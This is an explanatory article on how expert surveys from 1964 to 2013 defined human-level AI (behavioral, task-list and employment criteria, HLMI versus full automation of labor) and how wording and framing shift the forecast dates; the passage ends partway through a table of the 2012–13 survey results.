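# How expert surveys define human-level AI: from the Turing test and the employment test to "high-level machine intelligence" and "full automation of labor"

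## The three older ways of defining human-level AI

Human-level artificial intelligence is a loose term for machines that can do the mental tasks people do and, in some definitions, the physical ones too. Since the 1960s, researchers have asked experts when such machines will arrive. The answers, usually a year or a probability, mean little without the survey's milestone wording, which is the sentence in the questionnaire that defines what must be true for human-level AI to have arrived.

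Survey writers could draw on three older ways of defining human-level AI. In 1950, Alan Turing proposed judging a machine by whether it could pass for a person in conversation. This is a behavioral criterion, which considers only what the machine does, regardless of what goes on inside it. Others used a task-list criterion, naming particular feats such as beating the world chess champion. An employment criterion measures how much of people's paid work machines could do.

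### Why a survey needs a milestone wording

"Human-level" is ambiguous even among people who use the term every day. AI Impacts (2014), a research group that studies AI forecasts, noted that a machine at least as good as a person at every mental skill would in practice be far better at many of them, and so hardly "human-level". A looser reading, in which the machine is superhuman at some skills and lacks others but is competitive with a person overall, is hard to define precisely. Price also matters, because a machine that matches a person at enormous expense could exist for an unknown time before one cheap enough to replace anybody.

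*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. One group forecast "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another forecast "full automation of labor" (FAOL), which applies the same standard to every occupation. The combined forecasts gave an even chance of HLMI by 2047, but of FAOL only by 2116.

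The two forecasts are 69 years apart, although HLMI and FAOL look like nearly the same event, since an occupation seems to consist of tasks. The definitions may not explain the whole gap, because the questions also differed in other ways. Only the HLMI question came with an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and only the FAOL question followed a series of questions about particular jobs. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what explains the gap. Respondents to the 2016 survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), also expected FAOL much later than HLMI, with an even chance of FAOL only after 122 years.

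HLMI has two meanings, which can mislead anyone comparing surveys. The 2012 definition refers to machines that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human, while the 2016 definition refers to machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

The comparator is the human the designers compare the machine to. It may be a typical person, the median paid worker or the best expert. These standards can be far apart. For example, a program that plays chess better than a typical person is a much smaller achievement than one that beats the champion. Coverage is how much human work the machine must be able to do, which may be most of it, 80%, 90% or all. At full coverage, the forecast is about when machines will be able to do the last remaining task, because a single task they can't do is enough to delay the milestone. A cost clause adds that the machine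 must do the work more cheaply than a person.

Another distinction is between feasibility, whether a machine could do the work, and adoption, whether anyone is using it to do so. Grace and colleagues told respondents to consider feasibility. They defined an individual task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build the system in under a year, if it chose to. A law against driverless trucks would therefore not affect the date when truck driving becomes feasible.

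Even with the milestone fixed, designers can ask for its date in two ways. In the fixed-probabilities framing they give the respondent three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and ask in how many years the milestone will reach each. In the fixed-years framing they give three horizons, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and ask how likely the milestone is by then. Grace and colleagues gave half their respondents each version. They fitted a gamma distribution, a flexible curve often used for waiting times, to each person's three points, and then averaged the curves. If $F_i(t)$ is the probability that person $i$ gives to the milestone arriving within $t$ years, the combined curve for $n$ people is

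$$F(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i(t),$$

and the headline date is the one at which $F(t)$ reaches 0.5.

Framing has a large effect on the answers. Under the same 2016 definition of HLMI, people who answered in fixed years put the 50% chance 34 years away, while people who answered in fixed probabilities put it 17 years away. Earlier rounds of the survey showed the same tendency. Grace and colleagues do not know which framing is more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight. Anyone attributing a change of date to a change of definition therefore first has to check that the framing stayed the same.

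### The behavioral criterion: Turing's imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing faced the problem of defining terms, which surveys would later face too. He considered answering the question "Can machines think?" by the ordinary meaning of the words, but observed that if common usage fixes the meaning of "think", the way to answer is a statistical survey such as a Gallup poll. "But this is absurd," he wrote, and he replaced the question with another.

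Turing objected to letting a poll decide what a word means. This objection has little force against surveys whose designers define a milestone themselves and ask people only when it will happen. It is a stronger objection to a survey that asks about "human-level AI" without defining the phrase, since each respondent then has to supply a meaning.

Turing proposed replacing the original question with one about a party game. A man and a woman sit in one room and exchange typewritten messages with an interrogator in another, who tries to work out which of them is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. Most people who speak of the "Turing test" today mean a simpler version in which the judge only has to tell the machine from a human.

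The typewriter is there for a reason. Turing wanted to separate intellectual capacities from physical ones, and saw no point in penalizing a machine for its looks or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. He also thought that questions and answers could bring in almost any field of human endeavor. His specimen exchange covers a request for a sonnet, a sum and a chess problem. (The machine takes half a minute over the sum and gets it wrong by a hundred, which is a very human way to do arithmetic.)

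Turing himself raised the main weakness of the criterion. A man who tried to pass for a machine would fail at once because he is slow and bad at arithmetic, and a machine might likewise fail to pass for a man because it thinks in a very different way. Turing called this objection very strong, but he answered that it need not trouble anyone if a machine does manage to play the game well. Failure therefore proves little, although success is meant to count for a great deal.

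Turing also made a forecast. He believed that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about $10^9$ would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. This is nearly a modern survey item, with a date, a rough comparator, a time limit and a pass mark. The top award of the Loebner Prize, a yearly contest for conversational programs, was expected to set different conditions. A program would have to fool half the judges over thirty minutes while also interpreting sound and pictures, according to *What is AGI?* (2013), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A survey question about "passing the Turing test" could mean either of these tests, which are not equally hard.

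### The task-list criterion: champions and theorems

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, made the best-known list of feats in an address to operations researchers in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957. They predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it, and that computers would also discover and prove an important new theorem and write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. A fourth prediction, that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of qualitative statements, concerned psychologists more than machines. *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958) published the list, and Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints the predictions.

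Simon and Newell argued that heuristics, rules of thumb that guide a search without guaranteeing a result, would bring management problems within a computer's reach. Operations research had done well with problems that people can state in numbers and solve by a known procedure, but most executive decisions are of another kind, such as how to word a sick-leave policy or judge a public relations department. The three machine feats were evidence that computers were beginning to handle such problems, and each had a crude forerunner in the same lecture: programs that played rudimentary chess, a program that found proofs, and a computer at the University of Illinois that composed music.

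So the address did not offer the list as a definition of human-level AI. It set a ten-year deadline for the feats, but placed the general goal of machines that can handle every problem to which the human mind has applied itself only in "a visible future".

Inferring general intelligence from a feat requires a further premise, and Newell and two colleagues came close to supplying it for chess. In a 1958 passage that MIRI quotes, they wrote that whoever devised a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavor. A little later they cautioned that there might be a trick, something that was to human thought as the wheel is to the leg, which would work very well without helping anyone understand how people play chess, but they saw no such trick in sight. As late as 1976, the statistician I. J. Good still held that a program of grandmaster strength would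 bring machine "ultra-intelligence" very near.

IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 without having general ability. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) uses it as the classic example of a narrow system, because it could not apply its skill to another domain unless people substantially reprogrammed it. Feats are useful in a survey because everyone can tell whether a computer has won a chess match. They also set an unusually clear and usually high standard of comparison, such as a chess champion or a working mathematician. But a list of feats covers only some human abilities, and it can stand in for general ability only until someone finds a special way to do the items on it.

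Later authors looked for tests that would be harder to pass with special-purpose methods. MIRI describes a "coffee test", in which a robot must enter an unfamiliar American house and work out how to make coffee, and a "robot college student test", in which a machine enrolls at a university, takes classes as people do and earns the degree. The second comes close to testing whether a machine can learn whatever it encounters.

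### The employment criterion: from "any work" to a list of jobs

Simon also made a broader forecast in a 1960 essay on whether machines would manage the corporation. He predicted that in much less than twenty-five years people would have the technical capability to substitute machines "for any and all human functions in organizations". The economist Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, quotes the passage and highlights Simon's qualification that this capability "says nothing of how we shall use them".

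Simon's reason was comparative advantage, the principle that work goes to whoever is relatively better at it. If computers do arithmetic a thousand times faster than bookkeepers but take dictation only a hundred times faster than stenographers, then the share of bookkeepers in the workforce should fall and the share of stenographers should rise, even though computers are faster at both jobs. The distinction between feasibility and adoption is about as old as the employment criterion. RAND's *What have computers to do with management?* (1959) had argued similarly a year earlier that once the programming problems are solved, the choice between man and computer depends less on feasibility than on economic and other consequences.

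In the shorter version that people remember, machines would be capable, within twenty years, of doing "any work a man can do". AGIRecord (*simon-1965*), a web catalogue of AI predictions, attributes this wording to Simon's *The shape of automation for men and management* (1965). *This week in The History of AI* attributes it to another of his works, *The New Science of Management Decision*, so the wording is more certain than the date it first appeared. As a milestone, it covers all work, but its comparator ("a man") is vague and it has no cost clause. The word "capable" makes it a claim about feasibility.

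Forty years later Nils Nilsson, another early leader of the field, turned the idea into a test. In the 2005 article *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* he claimed that machines with real human-level AI would necessarily be able to do most of the tasks people are paid to do. He proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test", which AI programs pass if they can do the jobs people ordinarily do. Progress could then be measured by the fraction of jobs that machines perform acceptably.

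To show that he meant real jobs, Nilsson took a sample of 22 from the job classifications of America's Job Bank, a US government employment service. Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* reproduces the sample, which includes computer programmer, paralegal, geographer, dishwasher, roofer's helper, home health aide, and marriage and family counselor. Nilsson (2008), in *Human-Level Artificial Inteligence & Cognitive Science*, told a Stanford class that the full list had more than 1,500 jobs. He expected colleagues to protest that this was far too difficult. His reply was "Just what do you think human-level AI means?", since humans do all of those things.

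Nilsson's employment test includes manual work, which Turing's game does not. It also allows partial credit, since machines might do a tenth of the jobs and later a third, whereas a machine in Turing's game either fools the interrogator or fails. The standard is modest because machines need only do the work "acceptably", not better than a person. Nilsson was less definite about how much work machines must be able to do. He wrote of "most of the tasks" in one place and a fraction of jobs in another, without dwelling on the difference between a task and a job.

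MIRI notes that Nilsson first wrote that programs must be able to perform the jobs, and later specified that testers need only ask whether people have the capability to automate them, whether or not anyone has done so. He chose this partly because many of today's jobs will probably disappear anyway, as making buggy whips did. A count of jobs actually automated would mix up progress in AI with changes in what people want to buy.

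Nilsson also argued for building general-purpose, "educable" systems that could learn any of the thousands of jobs people do, rather than a special-purpose system for each job. Such a system would start with a minimal, although extensive, set of built-in abilities, including the ability to improve by learning. His test doesn't require this approach. Fifteen hundred unconnected programs, one for each entry in the job bank, would get full marks for the fraction of jobs they could do. Separate programs like these could also meet a milestone that refers only to "machines".

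MIRI leaned toward the employment test as its working definition and suggested making it stricter with a fixed list of economically important jobs and a vocational exam for each. It conceded that this was a little unfair, because probably no single human could pass every exam. The employment test in effect compares machines with a whole workforce, one occupation at a time.

### Documented descent and resemblance

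Later survey wordings resemble all of these older definitions, but even a close resemblance doesn't show that one wording came from another. Descent is documented only when the later paper cites or names the source of its wording.

Some definitions of human-level AI can be traced to earlier work through explicit references. Adams and colleagues name Nilsson, quote his statement about tasks performed for pay, and adopt it as their practical goal. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) uses the "typical human" definition of HLMI and names Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, who ran the earlier survey. Turing's influence on Nilsson is documented too, even though Nilsson brought up the Turing test in order to replace it.

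Simon said that his and Newell's predictions "had nothing to do with the Turing Test", although chess comes first among them and also appears in Turing's specimen questions of 1950. He was replying to the computer scientist William Rapaport, who had asked him for a reference while writing a paper on the Turing test. *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998) contains the exchange. Likewise, the similarity between Simon's "any work a man can do" and the "every task" of 2016 does not establish that one came from the other.

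A citation also does not show that a later definition borrowed every feature of the earlier one. Adams and colleagues adopted Nilsson's goal but not his list of jobs, and arranged their own milestones along human development from birth to adulthood. Comparator, coverage, cost and feasibility each need separate evidence of borrowing. The rule will miss some borrowing too, because researchers often do not cite what everyone around them already knows. Nilsson is a rare case of a personal link, since he later reworded a survey question himself.

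## What surveys asked between 1964 and 2011

The RAND Corporation published one of the earliest surveys of this kind in September 1964. *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) asked panels of experts about scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war and future weapons. The automation panel forecast a machine that would score well on intelligence tests, and it forecast when automation would displace office workers, but it was not asked when machines would reach human level. The questionnaire therefore contained both a behavioral criterion and an employment criterion, four decades before Nilsson proposed replacing Turing's test with an employment test.

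### How the RAND survey worked

Gordon and Helmer used the Delphi method, in which experts answer a series of questionnaires without meeting. Between rounds, the organizers tell them how the group answered and why some members disagreed, and each expert may revise an earlier answer. The method is meant to let experts weigh each other's arguments without being swayed by persuasive speakers or famous names, and change their minds without having to back down in public.

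About 150 people received invitations, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Just over half of the 82 worked for or advised RAND. They included 20 engineers, 17 physical scientists, 14 mathematicians and logicians, 12 economists and five writers (Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke took part). The breakdown by profession has no category for computer scientists. Each panel received four questionnaires, roughly two months apart. The automation panel returned 10, 10, 15 and 19 responses to the successive questionnaires, so its forecasts are the opinions of a small group whose membership kept changing.

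The experts supplied most of the milestones themselves by suggesting, in the first round, developments that might occur within fifty years. In the second round, they divided 100% probability among a series of periods for each development, and Gordon and Helmer used each answer to calculate the year by which the development had a 50% chance of happening. Later, Gordon and Helmer asked directly for the years in which the probability would reach 50% and 90%. The study therefore used something like the fixed-years framing first and the fixed-probabilities framing afterwards. Across the panels that gave both dates, the 90% date was typically about 1.8 times as far in the future as the 50% date.

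### From "the most significant intelligence on earth" to an IQ score

The automation panel's main item on machine intelligence went through three versions. The first described computing machines becoming "the most significant intelligence on earth". Gordon and Helmer replaced this with the availability of a machine that comprehends standard IQ tests and scores above 150. In the last round, they added a note defining "comprehend" behavioristically, as the ability to respond to questions printed in English and possibly accompanied by diagrams.

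For the original version, the upper quartile of the answers was "never". For the first IQ version, the median was 1995, and the middle half of the answers ran from 1985 to 2025. In the final round, which included the added note, the median was 1990 and the middle half ran from 1984 to 2000.

Gordon and Helmer chose these figures as an example of what clearer wording can do, and they admitted that they could not point to a general pattern of success. Other things changed along with the wording, since new people joined the panel and members had seen each other's answers. The spread of opinion shrank for most questions that the panels answered more than once, and the typical automation item ended with 73% of its original spread. The spread of the IQ item fell much more, from 40 years to 16, when the note was added, so the note may well have helped.

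The panel also agreed about the IQ machine more closely than it usually did about events that far away. Gordon and Helmer found that disagreement grew with distance in time. If the median date for an event was $x$ years away, the quartiles were on average about $\tfrac{2}{3}x$ and $\tfrac{5}{3}x$ years away, a spread of about $x$ years. The median date for the IQ machine was 26 years away in the final round, so by this rule its spread should have been about 26 years, but it was smaller.

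The final version combines two of the older criteria. It counts only the machine's responses to written questions, as Turing's game does, and it requires a single named feat, like winning at chess. The passing score is unusually high, since fewer than one person in a thousand would be expected to score above 150 on a standard IQ scale. But a machine could qualify without being able to do anything except IQ tests. The word "comprehends" might have disqualified a special-purpose program, but Gordon and Helmer defined it as the ability to respond, which made the event easier to date and weaker as evidence of general intelligence.

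Turing may have influenced Gordon and Helmer, but there is no documented link. They do not cite him, and their word "behavioristically" could as easily have come from behaviorism, the school of psychology that studied only observable behavior. They cite Herbert Simon, but for a 1954 paper on how publishing an election forecast can change the result, not for his writing about machines.

### Displaced workers, altered genes and crash programs

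The item closest to the employment criterion was the automation of office work and services, "leading to displacement of 25% of current work force". Gordon and Helmer give its median only as a mark on a chart, but the chart lists developments in order of their medians and places this one between the automatic tracking of all aircraft (1974) and widespread automatic decision-making by management (1979). The date of 1975 sometimes given for the office item is therefore consistent with the chart.

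Unlike Simon's and Nilsson's criteria, displacement requires employers to install the machines and workers to lose their jobs. It doesn't require the machines to work as well as people, since an employer might replace clerks with a machine that does the work worse if it is cheap enough. The 25% figure is also ambiguous, because the "current work force" could mean all workers or only those in offices and services.

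Respondents to the study disagreed about whether more capable machines lead to job losses. Almost everyone on the automation panel considered unemployment from automation a very serious problem, and a third expected social upheavals. But one respondent to the study wrote that there is "no relation between level of technology and level of employment". If so, the number of displaced workers is a poor measure of what machines can do, since new jobs may appear as fast as old ones disappear.

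It is also hard to tell afterwards whether such a forecast came true. In *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, a review of the study for RAND, Bauman (2020) mentions among the study's successes that robotics have eliminated some jobs. That is a much weaker outcome than displacing a quarter of the workforce, by 1975 or any other date.

Gordon and Helmer separated feasibility from adoption most explicitly in an item on genetics. The science panel first estimated when chemical control over heredity would see "actual implementation". Suspecting that some of the disagreement came from the wording, Gordon and Helmer next asked about the feasibility of controlling hereditary defects, and in the last round about "feasibility (not necessarily acceptance)". The range of the middle half of the answers narrowed from 1982–2033 to 1990–2010. The median moved later, from 1993 to 2000, though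 it should have moved earlier if the panelists had only stopped allowing for public resistance.

Gordon and Helmer kept acceptance in another item, which asked about the widespread and socially accepted use of drugs that change personality. As the wording changed, the median fell from 2050 to 2000 and then to 1983, a drop of 67 years for what was supposed to be the same development. But the panel was small and its membership shifted. Gordon and Helmer only conjectured that sharper wording had narrowed the range of answers, and they were even less sure why the medians had moved.

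The weapons panel came closest to measuring how much adoption adds to the uncertainty. Its members dated each weapon twice, once assuming that policy stayed the same and once assuming that a government launched a crash program to build it. They expected a crash program to at least halve the wait for more than half of the weapons. In the final round they gave forecasts without either assumption, so they had to guess whether there would be a crash program. Judging by the spread of answers, these forecasts were about 30% less precise than those that assumed no change in policy, and Gordon and Helmer attributed the loss to the extra guess. Respondents don't have to make this kind of guess under Grace and colleagues' much later definition of feasibility, which assumes that a leading laboratory has chosen to build the system. Nothing suggests that Grace and colleagues took the idea from RAND.

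Even the cost clause has a forerunner in 1964. Gordon and Helmer asked about "economically useful" desalination and about weather control at "acceptable cost", but they set no such condition for the IQ machine.

### Two studies from the early 1970s

In a 1972 poll, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field of machine intelligence estimated how many years it would take to produce a "computing system exhibiting intelligence at adult human level". Donald Michie, a leading British AI researcher at the University of Edinburgh, published some of the results in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973).

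This question is much closer to a modern survey question than anything in the RAND study, because it is about human-level intelligence as a single event. On a natural reading, the word "exhibiting" makes the criterion behavioral, and the machine is compared with an adult human. But the question doesn't specify a test or any tasks, and it is unclear which adult the respondents should have in mind or whether the machine has to match that person at everything.

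Later summaries report the answers differently. A table in Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) gives 0% for five years, 1% for ten, 17% for twenty, 19% for fifty and 25% for more than fifty, which add up to only 62%. Michie's article has no percentages for this question in its text, only a graph. According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, the respondents were roughly divided between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50.

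The figures in the table are most likely numbers of people, which would mean that 62 of the 67 answered. The table below converts them into shares on that assumption.

| Years until "adult human level" | Figure in Müller and Bostrom's table | Share if the figures are head counts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 10 | 1 | 2% |
| 20 | 17 | 27% |
| 50 | 19 | 31% |
| More than 50 | 25 | 40% |

On this reading, about 60% of respondents expected the milestone within fifty years, or by about 2022, and 40% expected it to take longer. Taken at face value, the printed percentages show only a quarter expecting it to take longer.

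In the same article, Michie gave a far more detailed standard than the poll question did. He listed seven things that a working model of an "integrated cognitive system" should be able to do, including planning from an internal representation of its surroundings, recovering when a plan fails, working out its own approach to new goals and learning from past failures. The Apollo guidance computer, which could take a spacecraft to the Moon and back, earned a significant mark on only one of the seven. Michie thought a trip to the tobacconist would be much harder for a machine, because the stairs might be blocked or the front door locked. His list is not purely behavioral, since it requires an internal representation, and it describes a primitive working model rather than human-level performance.

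Discussing robotics, Michie also remarked that a chess amateur can see how much better a grandmaster plays, but nobody is an amateur at finding the way around a room or putting objects together by hand and eye. Everyone has practiced these skills for most of their waking life and is in effect a grandmaster at them. An ordinary adult is therefore a very demanding standard if "adult human level" includes such skills, which the poll left each respondent to decide.

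The same poll probably also appears in a 1973 conference paper, *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*. AI Impacts found a table there that seems to contain the same data, and noted that it is unclear whether Michie ran the poll himself. The paper reports a different exercise, a Delphi study of AI experts. Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, who worked at the Lockheed and Stanford research institutes in California, divided AI into areas and imagined products that progress in each might lead to. The experts then estimated when each product would exist as a prototype and when it would be on sale, and judged how possible and desirable its applications were.

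A list of products is a task-list criterion with a commercial slant. It avoids defining intelligence, because the experts only have to picture a particular device. Firschein and colleagues thought machines were still far from intelligence comparable to human thought, so it made sense to ask about steps along the way. Their separate dates for a prototype and a product on sale also distinguish things that the RAND office item had combined. A prototype shows that a product is feasible. A product on sale need not be widely used, but someone must expect people to pay for it, which is a loose cost test.

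### The AI@50 vote of 2006

The next poll on Müller and Bostrom's list took place more than thirty years later, at AI@50, a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College. The conference marked fifty years since the 1956 summer meeting there, which is usually considered the start of AI. All the surviving participants of that meeting attended, along with graduate students and a few theoreticians. Attendees voted on multiple-choice questions with wireless handsets. The organizers did not publish the results but gave them to Müller and Bostrom, who published a selection.

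One question was when, at the earliest, machines would be able to "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". Of the 123 people who voted, 6 chose within 10 years, 3 chose 11 to 25 years and 14 chose 26 to 50 years. Fifty (41%) chose more than 50 years, and another 50 chose never.

The wording closely follows the 1955 proposal for the original meeting, in which John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon conjectured that "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" could in principle be described so precisely that a machine could simulate it. Müller and Bostrom quote this sentence, but they do not say that the organizers of the vote took their question from it. Given the occasion, the organizers very likely did, but under the strict rule this still counts only as a resemblance.

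The question doesn't fit neatly under any of the three older criteria, because it doesn't involve a conversation with a judge, a list of feats or jobs. Like the 1955 proposal, it covers every aspect of intelligence, so a machine that simulated all but one would not qualify. But it omits the proposal's condition that people first describe each aspect precisely, so a machine that its builders did not understand could count.

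Two more questions from the same day brought that understanding back in. The table compares the three votes.

| What had to happen | Votes | Within 50 years | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence | 123 | 19% | 41% |
| People understand the brain's basic mental steps well enough to simulate human thought | 89 | 49% | 21% |
| People understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate human thought | 110 | 46% | 14% |

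Some of this gap is unsurprising, since people may understand how to build something long before anyone builds it. That explains later dates better than it explains "never". The phrase "every other aspect" may have led more voters to answer "never" because it prompts them to look for one thing they think machines will never do, whereas "human thought" does not. The votes can't settle this, because different numbers of people answered each question and the answer options differed.

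The word "earliest" is also ambiguous. Someone who thinks a milestone might arrive in 20 years but will more likely take 80 could reasonably give either answer. Respondents who took the word literally should have given dates earlier than their best guesses, yet 81% of the votes were for more than 50 years or never. This audience was much more skeptical than those surveyed soon afterward.

### Small polls of enthusiasts, 2007 to 2011

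In August 2007 Bruce Klein, who worked for the AI company Novamente and the Singularity Institute, ran an informal survey about when we may see "greater-than-human level AI". Müller and Bostrom mention it only in a footnote and say it produced few numerical results. In this survey, the standard had moved from matching people to surpassing them.

Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel surveyed participants at a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a name used by researchers who want to build general ability directly instead of solving narrower problems. They published the results in 2011. They had 21 responses on paper, which were not anonymous, and Müller and Bostrom could not establish the response rate. Rather than choose one definition, they asked about three milestones:

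| Milestone | Year with a 50% chance |
|---|---|
| Passing a third-grade school exam, set for children of about nine | 2030 |
| Passing the Turing test | 2040 |
| Doing research worthy of a Nobel Prize | 2045 |

The dates get later as the comparator changes from a schoolchild, to someone who can pass for a person in conversation, to one of the world's best scientists. The middle milestone is a behavioral criterion, while the other two come from a task list. The same small group answered all three questions, so the 15-year spread can't come from a difference between groups of respondents, as it could in a comparison of two surveys. Anyone wanting a single date for "human-level AI" from this group could report 2030 or 2045, depending on which milestone they counted as human-level.

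According to Müller and Bostrom, Baum and his colleagues assumed that the Turing test captures all the intelligent behavior of humans and nothing else. That is a strong assumption, since Turing himself admitted that a capable machine might fail the test. For example, a machine could do Nobel-level research and still not pass for a person. The school exam and RAND's IQ test have the opposite weakness, because a program built only for exams might pass them.

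Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom asked a simpler question at the Winter Intelligence Conference in 2011. They asked respondents to assume that no global catastrophe would halt progress and give the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of "human-level machine intelligence". They received 35 anonymous answers, a response rate of 41%. The median year for a 50% chance was 2050.

The question was worded carefully, with three fixed probabilities and an explicit condition about catastrophes, but it didn't define the milestone. Müller and Bostrom observe that many of the 2011 group had also attended the 2009 conference, and conclude that the 2011 group was a bit more guarded in its expectations. That may be true, but the gap between the two surveys is 20 years if "human-level" means passing the third-grade exam, 10 if it means passing the Turing test, and 5 if it means Nobel-level research.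 Without a definition, nobody can tell how much of the gap reflects a change of opinion.

### Several criteria at once, and no line of descent

The survey questions did not move steadily over time from Turing's conversation test to lists of tasks and then to jobs. The table lists their main features but omits Klein's informal survey and the varied products that Firschein and colleagues asked about.

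| Question | Comparator | Coverage | Feasibility or adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gordon and Helmer, IQ item | People who score above 150 | One kind of test | Feasibility, since one available machine is enough |
| Gordon and Helmer, office item | None | 25% of the workforce displaced | Adoption |
| Michie | An adult human | Not stated | Feasibility |
| AI@50 | Human intelligence in general | Every aspect | Feasibility |
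| Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel | A child, a person in conversation or a top scientist | One feat at a time | Feasibility |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | "Human-level", undefined | Not stated | Feasibility |

The employment criterion appears in 1964 but not in the main questions of later surveys, even though Simon had already made his forecasts about work and Nilsson published his employment test in 2005. Only the AI@50 vote requires full coverage, which there means every aspect of intelligence rather than every task or occupation. None of the questions in the table requires the machine to be cheaper than a person.

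There is also little documented borrowing. Baum and his colleagues named the Turing test in their question, and AI@50 almost certainly drew on the Dartmouth proposal, but nothing shows that the designers of any of these polls started from the wording of an earlier one. Müller and Bostrom later tried to phrase their questions so that they could compare the answers with those from these polls. Bostrom had helped write the 2011 poll.

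## How the 2012 definition, "most human professions", was written

For their 2012 survey, Müller and Bostrom kept the form of the question that Bostrom and Anders Sandberg had asked the year before. They replaced its undefined milestone, "human-level machine intelligence", with "high-level machine intelligence", which has the same initials but is defined as a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a ...".

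Müller and Bostrom wanted comparable answers and call the 2011 question "quite similar" to theirs, so there is a record of where the form of their question came from. They don't name a source for the definition.

### Three reasons for the wording

Müller and Bostrom expected certain words to put off certain groups of researchers and bias the results. They also thought it unclear what counts as intelligence, and whether machines and people can be compared on a single scale of it. They therefore based the definition on behavioral ability, the first of three reasons they give for it. A respondent only has to picture a machine doing an accountant's or a nurse's work. Since this behavior is paid work, the 2012 definition is both a behavioral and an employment criterion.

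Not every respondent liked this approach. In *Questionnaire Experts Comments*, a page of respondents' remarks on the website of PT-AI, a conference Müller organized, the AGI researcher Pei Wang wrote that intelligence may consist of general principles, such as adaptation, rather than skill at particular problems. If so, a machine with a very different experience of the world would solve different problems from people, and it might be intelligent without ever matching them in most professions. This is a fair point about intelligence, but it does little to weaken the survey, which only needs an event people can recognize when it happens.

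Müller and Bostrom also wanted to avoid the term "human-level", which they called a "rather elusive notion that generates resistance". Alexander Kruel met some of this resistance at around that time, when he emailed AI researchers about the risks of AI and asked when they expected "roughly human-level machine intelligence". Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, called human-level intelligence a largely meaningless phrase. Two other researchers in the same batch gave no date, though they seem to have had more trouble with the forecasting than with the wording. Nils Nilsson, the only one in the batch to give dates, first replaced the phrase with his own definition.

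The 2012 definition still mentions humans twice, but it doesn't set a single overall level that the machine has to reach. A machine could be far better than people in some professions and hopeless in others, and still qualify if it was good enough in most of them.

The third reason was that the term was new. Müller and Bostrom wanted to avoid "artificial intelligence", "singularity", "artificial general intelligence" and "cognitive system", because each would associate the questionnaire with a particular group or opinion. They didn't fully succeed. The questionnaire is titled "Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence", and the invitation told people that the results would appear in Bostrom's forthcoming book on superintelligence.

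Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, repeats the definition but expands HLMI as "human-level machine intelligence", a phrase the questionnaire had avoided in favor of the more neutral "high-level machine intelligence". Müller and Bostrom's paper on the survey concludes that AI systems will probably "reach overall human ability" by 2040–50, which is a good deal more than doing most professions as well as a typical human. People who cite the survey as a forecast of human-level AI are following Müller and Bostrom, but the question put to respondents did not use those words.

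### Why HLMI implies the Turing test and not the reverse

Müller and Bostrom consider it an advantage of their definition that a machine meeting it could very likely pass a classic Turing test. They don't say why, but one reason is that much professional work consists of dealing with people, and a machine that teaches a class or advises a client as well as a typical human has to be good at conversation. "Very likely" is about right, because the definition covers only most professions, and a machine could in principle meet it while failing at the ones that depend most on conversation. It might also fail the test by doing arithmetic too quickly, as Turing foresaw.

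Passing the Turing test doesn't show that a machine can do most professions, because the judge has limited time and sees only typed conversation. A machine could describe convincingly how to rewire a house without being able to do it, and five minutes of questions would not reveal whether its tax advice would hold up in an audit. The 1960s program ELIZA showed, as Bostrom mentions, that a computer could impersonate a psychotherapist, but doing so requires far less than treating patients.

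If HLMI implies the ability to pass the Turing test, but not the reverse, a consistent forecaster should date HLMI no earlier than the first machine to pass the test. The available figures barely meet this condition, because the two dates are the same. Participants in the 2009 AGI conference gave 2040 as the year with a 50% chance of a machine passing the test, and participants in the 2012 AGI conferences gave 2040 for HLMI. The match may be a coincidence, since these were different meetings three years apart.

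### Four groups and a median of 2040

Müller and Bostrom polled four groups between November 2012 and May 2013. Everyone except the Greek association's members received a personal link by email and up to two reminders. Müller and Bostrom first asked which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI, so that respondents would think about what reaching it would involve before estimating a date. The table gives the median year for each probability.

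| Group | Members | Replies | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| AGI | Participants in two Oxford conferences on AGI in December 2012 | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| EETN | Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
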